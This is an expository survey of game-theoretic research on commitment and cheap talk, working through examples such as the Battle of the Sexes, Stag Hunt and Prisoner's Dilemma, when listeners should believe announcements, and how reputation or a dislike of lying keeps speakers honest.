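Announced probabilities help only if the listener can't see how the random choice turned out. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) point out in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* that followers sometimes see the leader's action before they choose, which makes randomizing useless, and sometimes know only how often the leader has taken each action in the past. Security patrols are an example of the second case. An attacker can learn over several months how often guards visit each terminal without knowing where they will be today. Bulinski and colleagues list several patrol systems built on this model, including one at Los Angeles airport and one for the US Coast Guard.

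### Vague announcements and the cost of listening

A speaker that can only narrow down its choice may do worse than if it had said nothing. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, study a leader that commits to a set of actions and later picks one. In their example, two identical firms choose how much to produce, and each wants to produce less if it expects the other to produce more. By their profit formula, each firm earns about 0.12 if neither commits. A firm that could commit to an output of exactly 1 would drive the other out of production and earn 0.4.

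Suppose the leader must choose between two vague commitments. It can promise an output above 1/8 and no higher than 1/3, or it can promise to stay outside that range. If it chooses the second, the follower may expect an output of 1/8 and produce about 0.73 itself. The leader would then like to produce about 0.23, but its promise rules that out, and its best remaining option is 1/8, as the follower expected. To avoid this outcome, the leader promises to stay inside the range. It produces 1/3 and earns about 0.08, a third less than it would without any commitment.

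The loss depends on the leader having to commit. If it could decline, it could secure at least its lowest payoff from simultaneous play. It could also do so if the available commitments divided its options into unbroken ranges, such as "less than a half" and "a half or more". In the example, the commitment to stay outside the range causes the loss because it leaves a gap in the middle of the leader's options.

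Commitment can also lose its value if the follower has to pay to observe it. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, in many standard games even a small cost of observing the leader's action produces the same equilibrium payoffs as if the follower couldn't observe it. If the follower can predict the action, it has no reason to pay to observe it, and the unobserved leader then has no reason to depart from its ordinary best reply. Commitment regains its value if the players are imperfectly rational and sometimes choose inferior actions. The cost of observation is a greater problem for a firm whose rivals must investigate what it has built than for someone who says "I'm going to the fight", because hearing a sentence takes almost no effort.

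### A game with adjustable agreement

The next example and its arithmetic don't come from the literature. They use the Battle of the Sexes to show how each side's gain depends on how far their preferences agree. The speaker values a meeting at place A at 3 and a meeting at place B at 1. A number c sets the listener's preference:

| | Listener goes to A | Listener goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker goes to A** | 3, 2 + c | 0, 0 |
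| **Speaker goes to B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 − c |

At c = 1, the speaker and listener have identical preferences. At c = 0, the listener doesn't mind where they meet. At c = −1, the game is the Battle of the Sexes with the payoffs used earlier.

The baseline is the mixed equilibrium. The speaker's payoffs are the same as in the Battle of the Sexes, so the listener again goes to A with probability 1/4 and the speaker's expected payoff is 3/4. If the speaker goes to A with probability p, the listener is indifferent when (2 + c)p = (2 − c)(1 − p), which gives p = (2 − c)/4. The listener's expected payoff is therefore (2 + c)(2 − c)/4 = 1 − c²/4.

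If the speaker announces A, the listener goes there too, as long as c is greater than −2. The speaker gets 3, a gain of 3 − 3/4 = 9/4. The listener gets 2 + c, and its gain is

2 + c − (1 − c²/4) = 1 + c + c²/4 = (1 + c/2)².

The listener's gain is 9/4 at c = 1, 1 at c = 0 and 1/4 at c = −1. The listener gains less as its preferences move away from the speaker's, but it always gains something. The speaker's gain doesn't depend on c, because only the speaker's own payoffs determine how often the listener goes to A in the mixed equilibrium.

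These numbers depend heavily on the baseline, which is least believable where the listener gains most. At c = 1, both players like A three times as much as B, yet in the mixed equilibrium each goes to A only a quarter of the time. Two real people with these preferences would probably both go to A without a word, and the announcement would then be worth nothing. The table compares five baselines:

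| What happens in silence | Speaker's gain | Listener's gain | At c = 1 | At c = 0 | At c = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed equilibrium | 9/4 | (1 + c/2)² | 9/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Each picks a place by tossing their own coin | 2 | 1 + c | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One coin that both can see decides the place | 1 | c | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| They always meet at B | 2 | 2c | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| They always meet at A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

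The last three columns give the listener's gain. In the Battle of the Sexes (c = −1), the same announcement can help the listener a little, make no difference or reduce its payoff by 2, depending on what would have happened otherwise. If the players already have a fair way of choosing the place, or a custom that suits the listener, some or all of the speaker's gain comes from the listener's loss. Such losses raise the question of who gets to speak first, and a listener may refuse a split it considers unfair.

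If the preferences conflict enough, the speaker's gain disappears as well. At c = −3, the listener gets −1 from meeting at A, which is worse than missing the speaker, so it goes to B whatever it hears. Without an announcement, the two would meet at B and the speaker would get 1. If the speaker announced A and went there, both would get nothing.

### Do correlated preferences decide the matter?

Preferences are correlated if outcomes better for one agent tend to be better for the other. The game with c suggests why correlation helps. The speaker chooses the announcement that is best for itself, and the more the two agree, the better that choice is for the listener. Leonardos and Melolidakis describe an ideal case in which, whatever the speaker commits to, the listener's best reply is also the one the speaker prefers most. If no payoffs are tied, the speaker then gets its highest payoff in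 the table.

In games at the opposite extreme, a player who gains by changing strategy alone never makes the other player better off. Leonardos and Melolidakis show that commitment does not benefit the leader in such games if any change that leaves a player's own payoff the same also leaves the other's the same. Even the best mixed commitment gives the leader only what it could have guaranteed itself against a hostile opponent, which is also its payoff in every Nash equilibrium. Matching Pennies is one such game.

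Between these extremes, the correlation between the two sides' preferences doesn't reliably predict how much they gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both partners prefer joint high effort to joint low effort, but the listener's best reply is low effort whatever the speaker announces. A speaker who announces high effort and keeps its word gets 5, 1 less than the baseline of 6, while the listener gains 2. Announcing high effort with probability p gives the speaker 6 − p, so randomizing doesn't help either. The speaker does best by announcing low effort, which leaves both payoffs at the baseline.

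A high correlation between the partners' payoffs is not sufficient for a gain, because it may come from outcomes that were never going to happen. In this example, the correlation across the four outcomes is −0.8, so conflicting preferences might seem to explain the result. But the correlation rises to about 0.88 if each partner can also wreck the project, which leaves the wrecker with 0 and the other with 1, or both with 0 if both do it. Nobody would choose this option, but it adds five outcomes that are bad for both. Announcing high effort still leaves the speaker with 5.

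Both sides can gain even when their preferences are negatively correlated. In the game of the careful or careless speaker, the correlation is about −0.28, yet the announcement "I will be careful" raises both payoffs from 0 to 2. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the listener's reply depends on the announcement, because the listener joins a careful speaker and avoids a careless one. In both games the speaker would rather break its word afterwards, so the calculation has to assume that it won't.

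The Traveler's Dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994, shows the same contrast more sharply. Two travellers each claim a whole number from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, both receive that amount. Otherwise, the traveller with the lower claim receives that claim plus 2, and the other receives the lower claim minus 2. The best reply to any claim above 2 is to claim 1 less. In the only equilibrium, both claim 2 and get 2. Leonardos and Melolidakis note that the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when only the two lowest claims are available.

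If a traveller truthfully announces a claim of 100, though, the listener claims 99 and receives 101, while the speaker receives 97. The listener undercuts the speaker, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a higher claim by the speaker leads the listener to claim more too. Leonardos and Melolidakis calculate that the speaker can do slightly better by choosing among 100, 99 and 97 with equal probability. The listener still claims 99, and each expects 98⅓. Both announcements give the players far more than the equilibrium payoff of 2. But Leonardos and Melolidakis point out that in experiments, travellers who can't commit behave much more like this speaker and listener than the equilibrium predicts, so the real gain is probably far smaller.

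When an announcement alone can't change the listener's best reply, a payment might. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study leaders who can also commit to paying the follower for particular outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a payment of 1 is just enough to make the listener willing to choose high effort, whatever the speaker does. If the speaker also works, the payment brings its payoff back down to 6, so it gains nothing. If the speaker slacks, it keeps 7 and the listener gets 6. The speaker therefore does best by paying the listener to work while it slacks. A conditional commitment, such as "I'll work if you do", would also change the listener's reply.

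### When neither knows what the other prefers

So far the speaker has known the listener's payoffs. In *Communication, renegotiation and coordination with private values*, Heller and Kuzmics (2024) consider two players who want to coordinate but don't know which outcome the other prefers or how strongly. The players can talk before they act. Such games have many very different equilibria, including some in which the players ignore what they hear, so Heller and Kuzmics keep only the "communication-proof" ones. These are equilibria that the players wouldn't change if they had a new opportunity to talk and renegotiate.

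In every surviving equilibrium, the players coordinate, and they choose the outcome they both prefer whenever there is one. If they still risked miscoordinating, both would welcome another conversation to remove that risk, and the equilibrium would fail the test. It would also fail if both preferred A but were going to choose B, because a short conversation would be enough for them to switch.

The players reveal only which outcome they prefer, not by how much. A player who could get their way by claiming to care a great deal would do so even if they cared very little. Insisting on a place at the risk of missing the other person could make this claim believable, since only someone who cared strongly would take that risk. But in a communication-proof equilibrium, there is no risk of missing each other. If the players disagree, something else has to determine where they meet, such as a custom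 of meeting at A unless both prefer B.

Heller and Kuzmics also find that these equilibria are robust to changes in what the players believe about each other. They are also efficient, meaning that no other arrangement would make some players better off without making others worse off, judged when each player knows only their own preferences.

An honest announcement by one side can have the same three features. In the game with c, a speaker who doesn't know c can still announce A, provided c is above −2. The two always meet, they meet at A if both prefer it, and the listener learns which place the speaker prefers but not how strongly, while the speaker doesn't learn how much the listener cares. At c = −1.9, meeting at A is worth 3 to the speaker and 0.1 to the listener, while meeting at B is worth 1 to the speaker and 3.9 to the listener. The speaker still does best to announce A, although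 the combined payoff is only 3.1 at A and 4.9 at B.

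## When should a listener believe an announcement?

The gains described so far go to speakers whose listeners believe them. A listener with no guarantee that the speaker is honest can start by asking why the speaker would want to be believed. Farrell and Rabin think people do this in ordinary conversation, first taking the words in their usual meaning and then considering whether the speaker has a reason to mislead them.

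### Two tests of an announcement

In Farrell and Rabin's example of a small town with a bad diner, Susan tells Roberto that she is going to one of the good restaurants. If Roberto believes her, he will go there, and she will then want to go there too. Farrell and Rabin call an announcement self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out if the listener believed it. This holds exactly when the announced action and the listener's best reply form a Nash equilibrium.

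Susan's announcement is also self-signalling, which means that she would want Roberto to believe it only if it were true. If she were really going somewhere else, she would gain nothing by sending him to this restaurant. An announcement can be self-committing without being self-signalling, as the Stag Hunt shows:

| Game | Announcement | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | "I'm going to my favourite" | Yes | Yes |
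| Stag Hunt | "I will hunt stag" | Yes | No |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | "I will put in high effort" | No | No |
| Careful or careless speaker | "I will be careful" | No | No |
| Matching Pennies | "I will show heads" | No | No |

In 1988, Farrell argued that a listener should believe any self-committing announcement. By this test, the listener should believe a hunter who says "I will hunt stag", and both hunters then get 9. The careless speaker's promise to be careful fails the test.

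### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann disagreed in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). Even a hunter who plans to catch hares benefits if the listener hunts stag, and so wants the listener to believe "I will hunt stag". If speakers say this whatever they plan to do, the listener learns nothing from it. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

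The listener should hunt stag only if it is at least 7/8 confident that the speaker will too. Suppose it initially believes that half of all speakers plan to hunt stag. All of these speakers announce it, and so does a fraction r of those who plan to catch hares. A listener who hears "I will hunt stag" should then believe it with probability 1/(1 + r), which reaches 7/8 only if r is 1/7 or less. If more than one in seven hare hunters would lie, the listener should catch hares. If it initially believes that only a quarter of speakers plan to hunt stag, the limit falls to one in 21 hare hunters.

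The same threshold applies to the speaker. Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, describe a speaker who suspects that the listener will hunt hares, the safe choice, whatever the speaker says, but sees some chance that the listener will believe the announcement. The speaker keeps its word only if that chance is at least 7/8. If the chance is lower, the speaker does best to announce that it will hunt stag and then hunt hares.

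The listener should hunt if it is confident that the speaker will, and the speaker will hunt if it is confident that the listener believes the announcement. If both are confident, their confidence is justified, as Farrell says, but if both have doubts, those are justified too, and Aumann's objection holds. The payoffs alone don't determine which of these will happen.

A sincere speaker gains far more from being believed than a liar does. If the listener hunts stag instead of hare, a stag hunter gains 9 and a hare hunter gains only 1. But both can say "I will hunt stag" without penalty, so the words alone don't reveal which one is speaking. If a hare hunter felt bad enough about lying to outweigh the gain of 1, they would no longer pretend, and the announcement would become self-signalling.

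Farrell and Rabin accept Aumann's logic but "suspect that cheap talk will do a good deal" to bring the hunters together. They compare the hunters' situation to collusion between two firms. One firm says "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine", meaning that each will resume full production if the other cheats. If the firms care enough about future profits, neither wants to cheat, so the proposal is self-committing. It isn't self-signalling, because a firm that plans to cheat also wants its rival to cut production. Yet antitrust law discourages such conversations, presumably because they sometimes work.

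This is a reason to doubt that announcements must be self-signalling to have an effect, but it doesn't show why listeners believe them. Laboratory results also partly support each side. Announcements often lead more people to hunt stag, but Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found that the effect depends on the payoffs in the way Aumann's argument suggests.

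### Has the speaker already chosen?

Farrell thought Aumann was right about speakers who have already chosen their action when they talk, but wrong about those who talk before choosing. Schlag and Vida (2013) model this distinction in *Commitments, Intentions, Truth and Nash Equilibria*. In their model, the listener believes the speaker's messages if the speaker would have no reason to lie to a listener who believed them, and otherwise ignores them all.

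Suppose the speaker talks before choosing. If the listener believes the message, both catch hares after "hare" and both hunt stag after "stag", because the speaker wants to keep its word in either case. The listener can therefore believe both messages, so the speaker says "stag" and gets 9. Now suppose the speaker has secretly chosen hare before it talks. If believed, it would get 7 by admitting this and 8 by claiming to have chosen stag. The listener therefore ignores the message, and talk no longer helps the hunters reach the better outcome.

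The distinction between talking before and after choosing explains how Farrell and Aumann could both reason correctly and still disagree. But Schlag and Vida assume that the listener believes any announcement it can consistently believe. If the speaker doubts this, Aumann's argument applies again. A person may also have decided to play safe long before speaking, even if they could still change their mind. Talking before choosing is not always better, either. In a game Schlag and Vida describe with three actions per player, talking after the hidden choice leads to the best outcome, while talking beforehand may not.

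### Speakers with private reasons

If both players know all the payoffs, it is hard to explain why a speaker would plan anything other than what it announces. Baliga and Morris offer a reason by assuming that the speaker knows something about its own costs that the listener doesn't. In their example, two firms decide whether to invest in new software. Investing costs 90 and returns 100 if both firms invest, but nothing if only one does. Each firm's payoff also changes by x if the other invests, whether or not it invests itself.

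| | Listener invests | Listener doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker invests** | 10 + x, 10 + x | −90, x |
| **Speaker doesn't invest** | x, −90 | 0, 0 |

"I will invest" is self-committing here, because a firm gains 10 by investing if the other firm does. Whether it is self-signalling depends on x. A speaker who doesn't plan to invest gets x if the listener invests and 0 otherwise, so it has a reason to lie if x is positive.

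Now suppose there is a 1/5 chance that the speaker's cost is 110, in which case it will never invest. Both firms know that the listener's cost is 90. The listener should invest only if it is at least 9/10 sure that the speaker will. Without talk, it can be at most 4/5 sure, so its expected gain from investing is at most 4/5 × 10 + 1/5 × (−90) = −10, and neither firm invests.

If x is −1, talk can solve this problem. A high-cost speaker would lose 1 if the listener invested, so it truthfully says that it won't invest. A low-cost speaker says that it will, the listener believes it, and each firm gets 9. If x is 1, a high-cost speaker would gain from the listener's investment, so it would make the same announcement as a low-cost speaker. The listener is again only 4/5 sure, and nobody invests, even though joint investment would now give each firm 11. This result depends only on how the listener's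 investment affects the high-cost speaker, so truthful talk would still be possible if x were negative for that speaker and positive for everyone else.

Baliga and Morris prove a general version. If the listener has only two actions, and every kind of speaker prefers that the listener take the same one regardless of what the speaker does, then no message can influence the listener in equilibrium, because every speaker would send any message that made that action more likely. The Stag Hunt has this structure, since every speaker wants the listener to hunt stag. If there is more than a 1/8 chance that the speaker will catch hares no matter what, no announcement can persuade a listener who reasons this way to hunt stag.

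A small change in the payoffs would remove the obstacle. Suppose hares are easier to catch when both hunters chase them, so that a lone hare hunter gets 6 instead of 8. A speaker who planned to catch hares would then want the listener to catch them too, and so would have no reason to say "stag".

For talk to be truthful, the speaker must also prefer the equilibrium that the truth leads to. Suppose x is −11 for a low-cost speaker and −1 for everyone else. If both firms invest, the speaker gets −1 and the listener gets 9. The speaker would rather keep the old software, so it pretends to have high costs. It really won't invest, so it has no wish to mislead the listener about its action, but it lies about the reason.

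The impossibility result is hard to extend to cases where the listener has three actions. One message can lead the listener to choose randomly between the speaker's favourite and least favourite actions, while another leads it to choose the middle one for certain. Speakers who rank the three actions the same way may still differ on whether they prefer this gamble to the middle action, so their messages can carry information.

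Two-way talk can have a similar effect. In another example, x is 1 and each firm's cost is 10, 90 or 110, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Medium-cost firms send one message, and low-cost and high-cost firms send another. Low-cost and medium-cost firms invest only if the messages match, and high-cost firms never invest. A high-cost firm only wants the other firm to invest, and the chance of this is 1/2 if it sends the same message as low-cost firms and 1/3 if it sends the medium-cost message. A medium-cost firm prefers its own message because the other firm is certain to invest if it sends that message too. The medium-cost firm expects a payoff of 11/3 from this message and 1/2 from the alternative.

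All these results concern speakers with private information. Baliga and Morris acknowledge that experiments and evolutionary models seem to support Farrell's view when both sides know the payoffs. Their argument against believing "I will hunt stag" is therefore strongest when the listener has a definite reason to think some speakers would never hunt stag.

### What a shared language adds

In *Language and Coordination Games*, Lo (2007) keeps the payoffs public and assumes instead that both players know what the words mean, and know that the other knows. In the Battle of the Sexes, a listener who hears one of two place names has four possible strategies: always go to the speaker's favourite place, always go to their own favourite, go to the place named, or go to the other place, which reverses the literal meaning. The mathematics alone gives no reason to prefer the literal reading to the reversed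 one. Lo rules out the reversed reading, so the listener either takes the words literally or ignores them.

Lo then repeatedly removes strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse:

1. A speaker who is going to a place wants the listener there too. Naming that place can only help, so the speaker never names one place and goes to the other.
2. The listener can work this out, so it does best to go wherever the speaker says.
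3. The speaker can rely on this, so it names its own favourite and goes there.

The only remaining outcome is a meeting at the speaker's favourite place. Lo proves that the speaker can secure the payoff from its best announcement if the game is self-signalling and every message is self-committing.

In Lo's investment game, each player gets 2 if both invest and 0 if neither does. If only one invests, that player gets −1 and the other gets 1. A speaker wants the listener to invest whether or not the speaker plans to, so no speaker says "I won't invest". The process stops once that message is eliminated. Every speaker says "I will invest", and the listener still can't tell which of them will. Ellingsen and Östling point out that the same happens in the Stag Hunt, where "I will hunt stag" is the only message left and both actions remain possible.

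A shared language guarantees that the listener understands the announcement, but it doesn't give the listener a reason to believe it. Farrell and Rabin similarly say that cheap talk can fail because the listener doubts it, but not because the listener can't understand it, at least when both people share a rich common language.

Sometimes a listener can believe a vague statement but not a precise one. In another of Lo's examples, a couple can go to the opera, go to a club or stay at home. If both go out, the speaker gets 4 if they go to different places and 2 if they go to the same place, and the listener gets the reverse. Each gets 1 if both stay at home and nothing if only one does. The speaker can't persuade the listener to go to the opera, because the listener knows that the speaker would then prefer the club. But each wants to go out if the other does, so "go out tonight" is believable.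 Talk guarantees each of them at least 2, whereas without it they might both have stayed at home and got 1.

### Starting from a naive speaker

Lo's listener gives some weight to every strategy that the speaker might reasonably follow. Ellingsen and Östling think that people facing an unfamiliar game reason in a more limited way, which they describe with the level-k model. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, and so on. In studies of new games, most players are at levels 1, 2 or 3, so level-0 play may be only something that level-1 players expect of others.

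Ellingsen and Östling add one assumption, which is that players tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying. In the Stag Hunt, when only one side speaks, this leads to the following behaviour:

| Level | As speaker | As listener |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Chooses by coin toss and truthfully announces the choice | Chooses by coin toss, whatever it hears |
| 1 | Says "hare" and catches hares | Does the same as the speaker announces |
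| 2 and above | Says "stag" and hunts stag | Does the same as the speaker announces |

A level-0 speaker doesn't understand the payoffs, so it has no reason to lie. A level-1 listener expects a level-0 speaker and therefore believes what it hears. A level-1 speaker thinks the listener chooses at random, so it expects 4.5 from hunting stag and 7.5 from hunting hare. It hunts hare, and it announces this honestly because it doesn't expect its words to have any effect.

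A level-2 speaker expects a level-1 listener, who will believe what the speaker says. The speaker can get 9 by saying "stag" and hunting stag, which is more than it could get by lying. A level-2 listener expects to hear "hare". If it hears "stag" instead, it concludes that the speaker is at level 0 and therefore truthful, so it hunts stag. Players at higher levels behave the same way.

Without talk, every player at level 1 or above catches hares and gets 7. With one-way talk, the players get 9 each unless the speaker is at level 1. If a third of players are at level 1 and the rest are above it, the average payoff rises to about 8.3.

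Ellingsen and Östling show that, leaving aside ties, speakers at every level are truthful in all symmetric games with two players and two actions each. In the Battle of the Sexes, the speaker says it will go to the event it prefers, and does so. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it admits it will put in low effort, because no announcement would make the listener work harder. From level 1 up, the two players always reach an equilibrium.

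The result extends to larger two-player games if one equilibrium is better for both players than every other outcome. With one-way talk, players who are both at level 2 or above always reach that equilibrium. In one such game, where each player can lose 50 from a wrong guess, players who don't talk reach the best outcome only at level 5 or above.

This offers a mechanism for what Farrell and Rabin suspected, but it doesn't refute Aumann. The level-2 speaker keeps its word because it is certain that the listener believes it, which puts its confidence well above the 7/8 threshold. The level-2 listener is right to believe "stag", but for the wrong reason, because it mistakes a calculating speaker for a naive one. Both are confident because of the assumption about level 0. Ellingsen and Östling report that talk has no effect in their model without the slight preference for truth. They see this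 as a reason to keep the assumption, because talk plainly does affect how people play.

Ellingsen and Östling also explain why a listener may want reassurance even when the speaker has no reason to do anything but cooperate. Suppose the listener can play safe and get 10, or take a risk and get 11 if the speaker cooperates and 0 if not. The speaker always does better by cooperating, so a listener who was certain that the speaker was rational would take the risk without an announcement. But many people wouldn't risk 10 to gain 1, and Ellingsen and Östling expect that hearing "I will cooperate" would make them more willing to do so. If this is right, announcements work partly because people aren't sure that others are rational.

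### When belief lowers payoffs

Even if the speaker is truthful and the listener believes it, an announcement can make the players worse off on average. Ellingsen and Östling's example is a version of Chicken, a game in which each player can be tough or yield:

| | Listener is tough | Listener yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker is tough** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Speaker yields** | 1, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Without communication, a level-1 player yields, because yielding has an expected payoff of 1.75 against a random opponent and being tough has one of 1.5. A level-2 player expects this and is tough, and a level-3 player expects toughness and yields. When one player can announce an action, a level-1 speaker says it will yield, and a level-2 or level-3 speaker says it will be tough. In each case, the listener does the opposite of what the speaker announces. One player gets 3 and the other gets 1, so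 the average payoff is 2.

If p is the proportion of level-2 players and the rest are at levels 1 and 3, the average payoff without talk is 2.5(1 − p)² + 4p(1 − p), or 2.5 − p − 1.5p². This is greater than 2, the average payoff with an announcement, whenever p is below 1/3. At p = 0.2, for example, it is 2.24. The announcement always leads the players to an equilibrium, but without talk they often both yield, which gives a higher average payoff even though it isn't an equilibrium.

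In games that aren't symmetric, speakers may also lie. The actions in the next example have no story attached:

| | Listener does Y | Listener does Z |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker does W** | 3, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **Speaker does X** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

W is always better for the speaker, and without talk, speakers from level 1 up choose W and listeners from level 1 up choose Y. But a level-2 speaker says "I will do X" and does W. Listeners at levels 1 and 2 believe the announcement and choose Z, which gives the speaker 4 and the listener nothing. Only listeners at level 3 or above ignore it. The others would have avoided this mistake by applying Farrell's test. The announcement isn't self-committing, because a speaker whose listener believed it would still rather do W. It also fails Aumann's test.

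Larger games can make deception harder to detect. Ellingsen and Östling construct a symmetric game from Q blocks of three actions each. It has only one equilibrium in which neither player randomizes, and silent players reach it if they reason at level 1 or above. When one player can talk, that player is tempted to lie about an action in one block. Once listeners have learned to distrust that lie, the speaker is tempted to lie about an action in the next block. The players are sure to reach the equilibrium only if they reason at level 2Q + 2 or above. With five blocks, this is level 12, far beyond what people seem to manage, so they would do better without talking.

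### Is a shared goal enough?

The listener in the Stag Hunt doubts the speaker because their interests differ slightly. D. H. Hodgson argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that agents may have no reason to believe each other even if their goals are identical. His agents are act-utilitarians, who always do whatever has the best consequences for everyone. They reason perfectly and know this about each other.

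In the argument set out in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* (2009), a speaker who has said "I will do X" will do X only if this has the best consequences. Often X has the best consequences only because the listener expects it and has planned for it. But the listener has a reason to expect X only if they think the speaker will do it, which requires thinking that the speaker believes the listener expects it. Each needs to know what the other expects before forming an expectation, so neither has a basis for forming one. Hodgson concluded that these agents would lose the benefits of truth-telling and promises. Adrian Piper, in *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, applies the argument to every act whose value depends partly on meeting or disappointing someone's expectations.

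Suppose two such agents want to meet at either of two equally good places, A and B, and the speaker says "I'm going to A". They meet at A if both take the words literally, and at B, which is just as good, if both take them in reverse. They could also both treat the words as meaningless. Farrell and Rabin agree that ignoring cheap talk is always consistent with rationality, though they call it absurd among people who share a language. "I'm going to A" is self-committing and self-signalling here, but only if the listener starts from the literal meaning, and Hodgson says the listener has no reason to do that.

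The philosopher Peter Singer replied that a statement can be true in only one way but false in many. If there are five places to meet and the listener is as likely to believe the speaker as not, an honest speaker meets the listener half the time. A speaker who names the wrong place succeeds only if the listener disbelieves it and then picks the right place from the other four, which has a probability of 1/8. Honesty is more likely to succeed, so a listener who sees this has a reason to believe the speaker. With only two places, though, honesty and lying both succeed half the time, so the argument doesn't solve Hodgson's problem.

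David Lewis answered Hodgson in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972). In the abstract on PhilArchive, he argues that Hodgson tacitly limits the agents to the premises stated in Hodgson's description of the example. Real agents would know more. For instance, they might know that people around them usually mean what they say and that others rely on this. An act-utilitarian who knows this has a good reason to tell the truth, because the listener will act on what the speaker says.

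A defender of Hodgson can object that this knowledge comes from a world in which people weren't all perfect act-utilitarians, and may not apply to one in which they are. The objection shows that the agents can't derive trust from their shared goal alone, but Hodgson doesn't establish that they would have no other grounds for it, as his argument requires. If they do expect honesty from each other, their goal gives them no reason to stop. Lo's common knowledge of language is one possible additional premise, and it is enough to restore communication when there are two meeting places.

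A slight preference for truth, as in Ellingsen and Östling, would also be enough. A speaker with this preference will be honest when honesty and lying work equally well, and a listener who knows this can believe the speaker. Hodgson would probably not have accepted this solution. Singer suggested that act-utilitarians could be honest in order to support a useful practice. The handout's reply, taken from Hodgson, was that they would be forming a habit of doing things they couldn't justify by their own principle, and to that extent would no longer be act-utilitarians.

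## What makes an agent keep its word when breaking it would pay?

A speaker may gain by breaking its word even when its announcement would help both sides. In the game of the careful or careless speaker, for example, the speaker would rather be careless once the listener has joined in. It may still keep its word if it wants to be believed next time, dislikes lying, or has given up the ability to do anything else. Each of these has drawbacks, and none works in every game.

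### A record of kept promises

Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, study a patient speaker who meets a long series of listeners, each of them only once. In their example, a firm can supply high or low quality. High quality is cheap to produce in half of all periods and expensive in the other half. The firm learns its current cost and announces the quality it intends to supply. It then chooses the quality while the customer decides whether to buy. The firm's payoff comes first:

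| | Customer buys | Customer doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| **High quality, when cheap** | 1, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **High quality, when expensive** | −1, 2 | −3, 0 |
| **Low quality** | 2, −3 | 0, 0 |

A customer should buy only if the chance of high quality is above 3/5. The customer sees the current announcement and a record of whether the firm kept its word in each earlier period, but not the firm's costs or what it promised and supplied in the past. The customer also doesn't know whether the firm is honest or opportunistic. An honest firm chooses its announcements to suit itself, but then does what it announced whenever it can. An opportunistic firm says and does whatever pays best.

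Earlier models of reputation usually included a type that always takes the same action. If the firm were known for always supplying high quality, it would earn 1 in periods when quality is cheap and −1 when it is expensive. A reputation for honesty is more valuable because it lets the firm adapt to its costs, announcing high quality in cheap periods and low quality in expensive ones. Customers stay away in the expensive periods, so the firm earns 0 then instead of −1. If a share p of periods are cheap, the firm averages p with a reputation for honesty and 2p − 1 with a reputation for high quality, or 1/2 and 0 when half the periods are cheap.

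A customer who hears "high quality" and doesn't buy must think there is at least a 2/5 chance that the firm will break its word. If the firm then supplies high quality, anyone who knew what it had announced should raise their estimate that it is honest by at least two thirds. If that estimate starts at 5 percent, it passes 60 percent after this happens five times, and customers then buy. This arithmetic isn't in the paper, and it assumes that the announcement gives no evidence of the firm's type. Customers who see only the record learn more slowly. Each refusal costs the firm 1, which it recovers in later periods.

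Once customers trust the firm, it is most tempted to lie when high quality is expensive. By promising high quality and supplying low, it gets 2 instead of 0. If nobody trusted it again, it would lose an average of 1/2 in every later period. Honesty is then worthwhile only if the firm values a payoff in the next period at 4/5 or more of the same payoff now. A firm about to close has no later periods to lose, so this threat gives it no reason to be honest.

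Patience isn't enough, however. In their 2020 working paper, Fudenberg and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which both honest and opportunistic firms always announce low quality and supply it, and nobody buys. If a firm announced high quality, the customer would take it for an opportunist. An honest firm couldn't correct this mistake by keeping its promise, because that would only extend a record that was already perfect.

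This equilibrium disappears if the firm sometimes has no choice. A contractor may be too ill to do good work, or an inspection may rule out bad work. An honest firm that can supply only high quality has to announce high quality, so customers can no longer treat that announcement as proof of dishonesty. If customers still refuse to buy, they must expect opportunists to break their word often, which makes a kept promise evidence of honesty. If each of these restrictions occurs in 1 percent of periods, then by the working paper's formula a sufficiently patient firm is sure of a payoff of at least 0.46, close to the ideal of 0.5.

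The theorem in the published paper covers any finite set of actions. It requires that every combination of available actions sometimes occurs, and that the speaker, when making its announcement, nearly always knows which actions will be available. Under these conditions, in every equilibrium, a sufficiently patient speaker of either type gets at least approximately what it could get by binding itself to the best available action each time.

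The second requirement matters because a speaker may have to break a promise it meant to keep. In 1992, the manufacturer Lincoln Electric promised to share its domestic profits with its workers, but losses at its new foreign operations wiped out the surplus. If the speaker is unsure what it will be able to do, the theorem also requires that every action it might announce has some chance of falling through. Otherwise an honest speaker could announce only safe actions and never fail, so a single failure would mark a speaker as dishonest.

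The result still holds when the record contains errors, such as those introduced by word of mouth. Surprisingly, it can fail if listeners see everything the speaker has announced and done. An opportunist then has to make the same announcements as an honest speaker, whose preferences may differ from its own. In one example, the opportunist's payoff is 1.75, although binding announcements would give it more than 1.8.

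At best, then, a reputation for honesty has the same effect as making the announcement binding. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, even a binding announcement gains the speaker nothing, so a reputation for honesty isn't enough.

### A dislike of lying

A speaker may also keep its word because it would feel bad about breaking it. Economists model this by subtracting an amount, k, from the payoff of a speaker who breaks an announcement. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, a partner who has announced high effort gains 1 by slacking, whatever the other partner does, so it keeps its word if k is greater than 1.

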